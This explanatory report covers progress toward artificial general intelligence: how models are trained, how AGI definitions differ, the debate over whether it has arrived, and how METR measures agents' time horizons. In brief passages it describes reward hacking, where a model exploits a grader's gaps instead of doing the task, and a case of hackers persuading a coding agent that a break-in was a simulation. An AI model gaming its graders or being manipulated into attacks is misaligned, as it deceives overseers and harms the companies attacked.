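# How far current generative AI is from artificial general intelligence, and what safety practices to adopt beforehand

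## What do generative AI, artificial general intelligence and a code of conduct mean?

Generative AI is software trained on large amounts of data to produce text, computer code, images, sound or actions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are its most familiar form. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work, though companies and researchers define it differently. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek among the companies that intend to build it. A code of conduct is a written set of practices that organisations agree to follow, usually without being legally required to.

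### From text prediction to agents

The program behind a chatbot is a large language model, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these weights in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives a passage of text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Pretraining lowers the average penalty over trillions of tokens.

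The model learns grammar and facts without anyone writing them in, because they improve its predictions. For example, a model completing a sentence about the boiling point of water does better if its weights somehow hold the answer. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that this makes next-word prediction unlike other narrow training tasks, Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. In his view, the task requires so much knowledge of the world that the range of things a user can ask for becomes open-ended. A chess program also trains on a single task, but skill at chess carries over to very little else.

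A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers add a second stage of training, called post-training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports how the company trained and tested the model, describes the aim of this stage as an assistant whose behaviour fits a written statement of values. Paid workers help by choosing between candidate answers.

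Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics comes from another part of post-training, reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. No person needs to demonstrate the solution, so the model can find methods that its training text never contained. Reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks, which have a quick and objective check, such as running a program's tests or putting a proof through proof-checking software. Tasks without such a check, such as writing a marketing plan or choosing a research topic, give the training program a weaker signal. If the grader misses a fault, the model can learn to exploit the gap instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's training data for this behaviour.

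A trained model still only turns an input into an output. Developers can turn it into an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps, by adding software often called a harness. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a browser or a code editor. The model replies with a command, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, an agent on a long job also writes notes to memory files and reads them back later. These notes record the agent's experience but don't change the model's weights, so the agent doesn't learn from that experience the way it would through training.

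Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes an extreme case. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The finished system boots on a laptop and has a windowed interface, a login screen and an installer.

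When an operating system is built this way, the model and the harness both contribute, which makes it harder to say how capable "the AI" is. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, tools included, because results for the bare model are less and less informative about how people will use it. They concede that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became cleverer on picking up a calculator. Safeguards also depend partly on what surrounds the weights. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Fable blocks some requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, which only vetted users can reach directly, has looser limits. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers generally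 combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage.

In December 2026 the strongest public systems are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models, all of which can work as agents. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on a combined index of tests, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second when OpenAI released it in November.

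### How the meaning of AGI narrowed

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where Gubrud (1997) argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would each destabilise relations between well-armed states. He thought people limit how fast a country can arm because they tire, make mistakes and go home to rest, so he needed a name for AI that could replace them. He defined it as AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples range from managing a mine or a factory to piloting an airplane and planning a battle. He did not require consciousness or a brain-like design. Much of the work he had in mind was physical,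 with AI directing the machinery.

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same phrase in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. He suggested it to the researcher Ben Goertzel, who used it as a book title. Legg also co-wrote the DeepMind paper in which Burnell and colleagues recount this history and quote the book's definition. It describes systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. The definition does not refer to jobs or output. Goertzel's circle rallied around the term during a lean period for AI research, and Goertzel told Musser that he regards the human level as an arbitrary point on the way to something higher.

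The economic meaning dates from April 2018, when OpenAI published a charter defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition without understanding itself. It could also be hopeless at unpaid work, such as raising a child, and worse than people at a large minority of paid jobs. However, the definition requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is harder than matching them.

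The charter's definition covers physical as well as office work, since nursing, building and farming are economically valuable. The restriction to office work came from how people in the field came to use the term. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that AGI at first meant a machine that could do any human task, including making coffee or fixing a car; as robotics fell behind computing, it came to mean one that could do the tasks a person can do at a computer, and later only the economically valuable ones among those. (The magazine says the term was coined in the mid-20th century, which is roughly when the ambition arose, but the phrase is more recent.) METR makes the restriction explicit, using AGI for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on difficult projects that last several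 months. The DeepMind paper's quotation of Gubrud's definition leaves out the words "industrial or military", a small sign of the same shift.

Because of these differences, a system can count as AGI under one definition and not another. Suppose a system drafts contracts, writes software and audits accounts better than professionals, over projects that last months, but cannot run a mine and learns nothing lasting after its release. It meets METR's definition if its skill extends to most other desk work, but it fails Gubrud's. It probably fails the one in Goertzel's book, because it can learn to solve new problems only through what fits in its notes. Whether it meets OpenAI's definition depends on how much of the economy's work is physical and on whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, which the charter does not specify.

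Other definitions of AGI are looser or stranger. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* explains the same mission using the phrase "generally smarter than humans". The chief executive's April 2026 restatement of the company's principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), keeps the mission but does not define AGI. METR's briefing records proposals to recognise AGI by its financial effects, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output, and some researchers now score models against a list of human faculties. Musser's article describes a further confusion between breadth and level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general enough to attempt almost anything but did most of it badly. Many people now use "AGI" to mean a system that is both general and far better than any person, for which the older word is superintelligence.

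### Five kinds of instrument

Commentators also use the term "code of conduct" loosely, for documents that differ in who writes them and in what happens to a company that ignores them. Five kinds matter for AI.

| Instrument | Who writes it | What gives it force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Companies, experts and public bodies, often jointly | The agreement of those who sign | The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
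| Technical standard | A standards organisation | Audits, and the demands of customers or regulators | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation |
| Company safety framework | One developer | The developer's own public promise | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Law | A legislature | Penalties | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act |
| International agreement | Governments | Promises between states, binding or otherwise | The Bletchley summit's mandate for a shared scientific report on AI |

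A technical standard is specific enough for an outsider to audit. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what an organisation's system for managing AI must contain, and independent auditors certify organisations against it, but certification does not guarantee that any particular model is safe. A safety framework is a developer's policy on its own models. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to testing its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing its findings. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, made a weak form of international agreement when they commissioned the series that includes *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), because the series produces shared evidence but restrains nobody. The UN, the OECD, the EU and 29 nations each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel.

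These categories overlap. A developer that declines to sign the EU code must still obey the AI Act, the EU law that the code helps companies comply with. Anthropic has a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, that covers both the California act and the EU code. The same test for dangerous biological knowledge could appear in a company's framework, a code and a statute, but different people can change each one. Anthropic can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy whenever it chooses, while changing the California act takes a legislature.

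### Why the two questions are separate

Some arguments about preparing for AGI can hold even if the predicted arrival date is badly wrong, though such arguments often rely on that date. Glenn, in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, argues that governments have given too little attention to the conditions under which AGI will first appear, because those conditions will determine whether any later superintelligence benefits humanity. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that the promise of imminent AGI is already skewing debates about AI's present effects on society. Neither position depends on the date, because any conditions that must be set before AGI appears must be set whether it is five or thirty years away, and present harms to workers or students do not shrink if AGI is close.

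Safety preparation may therefore be needed now, even if current AI is far from AGI. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged the model well below its own researchers and engineers at AI research. The model therefore already needs safeguards, although its research ability is a long way from AGI. Current AI is also already being misused. According to Mediasat's article, in August 2026 hackers persuaded the coding agent Cursor that a break-in was only a simulation and used it to attack seven companies. OpenAI predicted in its charter that AI would have broad social effects before AGI.

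A narrow gap makes delay more dangerous, and the charter itself raises the concern that the last stage of development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". But a narrow gap doesn't settle the matter in favour of a code either, because it is no evidence that a particular test detects a dangerous ability, or that a company will keep a promise once a competitor moves ahead. Someone who expects AGI within two years could consistently regard voluntary codes as useless and want a law, while someone who expects it in fifty could want strict rules this year on which bank accounts an agent may access. The size of the gap does affect which work should come first, because it limits how long developers have to try out a safeguard on weaker systems before stronger ones depend on it.

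## Has artificial general intelligence already arrived?

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Whether he was right depends mostly on the definition of AGI, and partly on how one combines test scores. Current models meet definitions that require strong performance in many fields. Definitions that require human-level ability in every major mental faculty, or better-than-human work in most jobs, are much harder to meet. In 2025, the best-known attempt to score models against the mental-faculty definition put GPT-5 a little over halfway to meeting it.

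### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing the yes-or-no question with a grid called Levels of AGI. It classifies systems by performance (how well they do a task) and generality (how many kinds of task they can do). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out the performance levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The lowest level is "Emerging". A "Competent" system matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

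Narrow systems reached the top of the grid long ago. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the original examples, which rate the chess computer Deep Blue as Virtuoso and the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold as Superhuman. Morris and colleagues rated the general-purpose chatbots of the time only as Emerging AGI. Todd's early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?* reports that they kept that rating in a 2025 update.

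The word "skilled" makes these levels harder to reach than they look. A model that drafts a better contract than a randomly chosen adult has not necessarily reached Competent at that task, because it is compared with people who have learned to do it. Todd defends this choice by arguing that employers don't hire people at random either. The grid is lenient in other ways. Systems are rated on what they achieve, regardless of how, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not required for it.

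Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid measures performance in fine steps but treats generality as binary. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how broad a range of tasks a system has mastered. The objection matters for current models because their abilities are very uneven. Suppose a model performs at the Expert level on 60% of tasks and at the Emerging level on the rest. To place it on the grid, someone has to decide which tasks belong on the list and how many count as "most". Todd, who uses the grid, concedes that the threshold for counting as general enough is ultimately arbitrary.

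### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the open-ended list of tasks with a fixed list of mental abilities. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its abilities and its skill at each. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on test results. Most modern IQ tests are based on this theory. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

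| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

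Both results are out of date, because the paper scores no model newer than GPT-5 and OpenAI has since released several stronger ones. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better when running as an agent, especially on memory, but doubted that it would get full marks in every domain. He also guessed that even 100 points might not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test.

The equal weights favour breadth, but they have the odd effect of counting speed on simple tasks, including reaction time and moving a mouse pointer, as much as reasoning. If speed were left out, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 60%. A larger change in the weights could move the score much further.

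Hendrycks and colleagues describe their target as human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI", and say that the score does not directly predict automation. Their framework tests what educated people commonly know and can do. It leaves out motor skills and specialised know-how, such as that of a tax lawyer or a surgeon. A system could therefore score 100 and still not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns most economically valuable work. The framework has no fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a new model by hand using the best tests available. This makes it harder for developers to train a model for the test, but two assessors might well arrive at different scores.

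### When an average hides a zero

Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the kind of average Hendrycks and colleagues use, is 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0%, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. If the missing ability is storing new memories, the system looks like a nearly complete mind by the first measure and like one that cannot learn anything lasting by the second.

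Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean goes wrong by letting strengths make up for weaknesses. Human abilities depend on one another: reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs long-term memory. A severe weakness in one therefore holds back the rest, as the slowest machine holds back a production line. His alternative starts from a formula that covers many kinds of average:

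M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, n is the number of domains, and p controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Rather than pick one value, Fourati averages M(p) over the whole range:

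Score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

The table applies these averages to the imaginary system and gives Fourati's results for the two real ones.

| Average | Nine domains at 100%, one at 0% | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 90% | 27% | 58% |
| In between (p = 0.5) | 81% | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's overall score | about 36% | 7% | 24% |

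Fourati uses a total of 58% for GPT-5, while Hendrycks and colleagues now give 57%. GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0%, because it scored zero for storing memories. It comes out at 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth to keep the formula from failing. The result depends too much on the size of that floor. With scores written as fractions of 1, the imaginary system's geometric mean is 25% with a floor of one millionth and 40% with a floor of one ten-thousandth. Fourati's overall score is less sensitive to the floor, but still affected by it.

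Fourati cites ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles, as outside support for giving GPT-5 a score of 24% rather than 58%. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on that test, which is closer to 24%. This is weak evidence because the two scales have no common unit. The argument about bottlenecks is stronger, and a model's failures at real projects are a better test of it.

The choice of average affects how far away AGI seems, but not whether it has arrived, because every average in the table reaches 100% only when all the domains do. Fourati and Hendrycks would therefore recognise the same system as AGI, though they would disagree about how much a score of 90% should reassure or alarm anyone.

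Fourati's argument also relies on the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this tendency general intelligence, which is different from having many abilities. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for it in language models by measuring how much of the variation in their test scores a single factor explained. In people the usual figure is 40–60%. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 it was 92%, and among four released from September 2024 onwards it was 64%. The fall suggests that models began to specialise once developers trained them to reason at length, but Krakauer warns that four models are too few to confirm this. The figures are also probably too high, because each new generation of models improves on nearly every test at once.

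### A profile instead of a number

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem of averaging by not combining the scores. Their framework, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

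Testing has three steps. First, the system attempts a range of tasks for each faculty. Developers must not have seen these tasks, since a model's score would be a poor measure of its ability if the answers were in its training data. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people attempts the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is a lower bar than the well-educated adult used by Hendrycks and colleagues. Finally, the testers calculate the share of people the system outperforms on each faculty and present the ten results as a profile.

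A reader commenting on Todd's essay objected that human ability is not fixed, because a mathematician with software can do far more than one with pencil and paper. The framework addresses this by fixing the conditions and giving people the same tools, although someone still has to choose which conditions are realistic.

Burnell and colleagues describe what different profiles would suggest, without setting a threshold for AGI. A system below the median person on any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, while one above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample. Most people would not meet that second standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten, though the real share is higher because human abilities are correlated.

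The profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems because most of the measurements had not yet been made. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said they were building new ones with academic researchers. They also criticise earlier frameworks, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Until testers fill these gaps, people can use the framework to decide what evidence to ask for when a company claims to have reached AGI, but the framework can't supply that evidence.

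### The case that AGI is here

Brockman did not say that Astra had passed any such test. He told reporters that AGI had come in pieces rather than in the single moment he once expected. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that he treated "computer use", in which the model operates ordinary software much as a person would, as a possible start of the AGI era. Earlier in the year, according to R&D World, he had put progress towards AGI at "70 to 80%" and predicted that AGI would come within a couple of years. He expected it to be uneven still, but able to handle almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer. Computer use matters a great deal by this standard because a model that can operate any program can at least attempt most office tasks.

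His best evidence is Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules and goal of a game it has never seen, without instructions. People solve essentially all of these games. Astra scored 99.9%, and on 96% of the levels it needed fewer moves than the typical human tester, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. In that set-up, the model could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7% (Forlini gives 66%) in the standard test, which deletes the reasoning after each move so that all companies' models face the same conditions. The higher figure seems the fairer comparison with people, who also remember what they have just tried. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, said that the result does not prove AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

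OpenAI was more cautious than its president, Greg Brockman. It made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials, Business Standard notes. Days before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. The technology writer M.G. Siegler concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) that AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was using it as one.

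Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, also called Astra AGI, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. He had already declared AGI achieved in March, but R&D World reports that he then defined it modestly, as an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app doesn't last. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. A system with a very narrow range of abilities could meet his definition, because it requires only one commercial success.

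Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more careful argument, which does not depend on Astra, in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. All four were then, or had recently been, at the University of California San Diego. They start from the premise that people have general intelligence. We judge that other people have it from how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and the four argue that fairness requires the same standard for machines. According to Johnson's account for the university, they take general intelligence to mean real competence across several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. It does not require a human-like brain, or perfection or mastery of everything, which no person has.

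They then sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy, the second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that the leading models had already reached the second tier, which is more than we ask of most people. They accept that models make things up, but point out that people often have false memories too. Their point about individuals seriously challenges stricter definitions. If most people would fall below the median on at least one of DeepMind's ten faculties, a weakness in one faculty cannot by itself rule out general intelligence.

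Philosophers responded quickly, many of them in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour is not enough to show intelligence, because a vast table listing a good reply to every possible input would converse perfectly without being intelligent. In his view, we can justifiably infer intelligence from a person's behaviour because we know that other people work roughly as we do, and we know that language models do not. This is a strong objection to the claim that models are intelligent, but it has less force against definitions of AGI based on performance, such as OpenAI's or the Levels of AGI. A table that outperformed people at most paid work would meet those definitions too.

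In the same discussion, Daniel Story objected that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent. They start from a human-centred description of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismiss tasks that involve controlling a body as a human-centred requirement. *Turing cycles* (2026) also objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which matters when considering autonomy. Chen and colleagues accept that models do not set their own goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. An oracle could be intelligent, but it could not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires "highly autonomous systems".

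### The case that it is not

Todd, who writes about AI and its social effects, agrees with much of this evidence but rejects the conclusion. He compares the models of early 2026 with the most prominent definitions and finds that they failed each one. They fell short of the median skilled person on the Levels of AGI, and of the full score set by Hendrycks and colleagues. They also failed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's definition, which requires a system to be at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. He argues that meeting OpenAI's definition would mean preferring to hire an AI over a person for almost any job, which was plainly not the case. His reading is stricter than OpenAI's charter, which specifies only "most" economically valuable work.

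Some of his examples were soon out of date. He wrote that models often failed at simple web navigation and could not finish a children's Pokémon game. By September, Astra was filling in forms and moving between web pages, often faster than a person, and it could complete the puzzle game *Portal* in a few hours. He also doubted that models could do tasks that took more than a couple of days, but Claude Fable 5.2 later worked for eight days on an operating system. Software is an unusually favourable case, however, because a model can test its own code. His other examples included organising a builder to redo a bathroom, running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat it, and learning from more than about a week of experience.

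Todd wants to keep the bar high mainly because an AI that can do almost everything a person can do would be more like an addition to the workforce, and could also do the research that produces its successor. An AI with narrower abilities remains a tool that makes its users more productive. He thinks the shift from tool to worker could matter as much as the industrial revolution. If people call today's models AGI and life goes on much as before, they may conclude that AGI was never important and fail to prepare for systems that meet the higher bar. He would prefer to drop the term and ask about specific abilities, such as whether AI can automate AI research or do most remote work at the cost of a skilled person.

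Todd and the San Diego academics therefore largely agree on the facts and disagree mainly about what to call them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, disputes the facts as well. In an October 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, he described language models as "deeply flawed imitators". He argued that people overrate them because of the Eliza effect, the tendency to credit a program with human qualities when it talks like a person. He had seen models mislabel the parts of an elephant and draw five hands when asked for three. He attributed these errors to models' poor performance on problems that differ from their training data. The mind has many parts that work in different ways, so he does not expect a system built around predicting sequences to reproduce all of it.

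Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the broadest version of this claim, because the model had never seen the games it solved. It doesn't show whether the same skill carries over to messier situations, where the rules can change and there is no score. Marcus also questions whether AGI is the right goal. His favourite AI system, AlphaFold 3, only predicts molecular structures, and biologists use it widely. He did co-write *A Definition of AGI*, though, which gave GPT-5 its 57%.

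### The contract that depended on the answer

For several years, a lot of money depended on what counted as AGI. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, its largest backer, included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the clause to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute between two companies. A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test, which OpenAI would meet only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors.

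In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products ran to 2032 in either case. These terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist, which is presumably why they wanted independent verification.

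The panel lost its role on 27 April 2026, when the companies replaced these terms. Under the new ones, described by Microsoft (2026), OpenAI will go on paying a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI. When reporters asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

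## How well do current systems do real work?

Three organisations published measurements of AI agents at work in November 2026, and their results seem to conflict. The nonprofit METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's own agents succeed a little under half the time on research tasks of only two to four hours. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the group's own work, and none met the standard for employees on any task. All three organisations tested recent models, and much of the disagreement comes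 from the choice of work, how testers estimated human times and the standard they set for success.

### From a success curve to a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, using the procedure described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent being tested. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate. The agent then makes several independent attempts at every task, and a program marks each one as a pass or fail. Staff also check for reward hacking and rescore runs where they find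 it.

Agents pass fewer of the longer tasks, so the results trace a falling curve. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives a formula for this curve that simplifies to:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks that take a person a time t. The horizon h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, because when t equals h the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. The number k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of h and k that make the model's actual record of passes and fails most probable. Turning the formula round gives the length of task that goes with any success rate p:

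t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/k)

METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026. The model's 50% horizon was roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, in the newsletter Faster, Please. Its reported 80% horizon of 3.1 hours determines the slope, k. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so (3.1/16)^k = ¼ and k = ln 4 / ln(16/3.1), or about 0.85. For a 40-hour task, (40/16)^0.85 is about 2.18, so the predicted success rate is 1/3.18, or about 31%. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours instead, which makes k equal to 1 and lowers the predicted rate for 40-hour tasks to 29%.

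The two values of k differ more at high success rates, as the formula shows when carried further:

| Success rate | Task length if the 80% horizon is 3.1 hours | Task length if the 80% horizon is 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 4 hours |
| 95% | about 30 minutes | about 50 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | about 10 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

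A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model can be much more reliable on some than on others. On tasks of about the length of GPT-5's horizon, a little over two hours, the model always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew in advance which tasks fell in which group could rely on the model far more than the average suggests, but the curve does not show which tasks those are.

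### How solid is the number?

Gary Marcus responded to the Mythos Preview result in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointing out that success half the time is a low standard for software that people have to depend on. The table supports him, since the horizon at 95% success is about a thirtieth of the horizon at 50%. He also objected that the tasks cover only software development. METR agrees that results on these tasks are weak evidence about other jobs, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

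Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measurements are unsound, citing problems with the original 2025 tasks and with the human times METR collected for them. The tasks involve no other agents, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment changes only when the agent acts. METR itself had listed these differences from ordinary work. The human times came from 286 successful attempts at 97 of the tasks, or about three per task. METR recruited the participants mainly through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work and could make tasks look longer than they are, although it added bonuses for finishing quickly.

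Witkin also found that about a third of the task families he could check had public solutions, which a model might have memorised. METR's March note offers a partial test of this. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to just over 7. A handful of machine-learning tasks caused nearly all of that drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, so the model may simply be very good at that kind of task. Even so, when so few tasks can change a horizon by 40%, there is reason not to read much into the difference between a 7-hour model and a 12-hour one.

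The fitted curve can give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Rare failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, and without them it could drop more steeply. Human times are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length.

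These errors affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every human time is too long by the same factor, all the models' horizons rise together and the growth rate stays the same. The reanalysis could not test for bias from METR possibly giving its harder tasks to stronger people.

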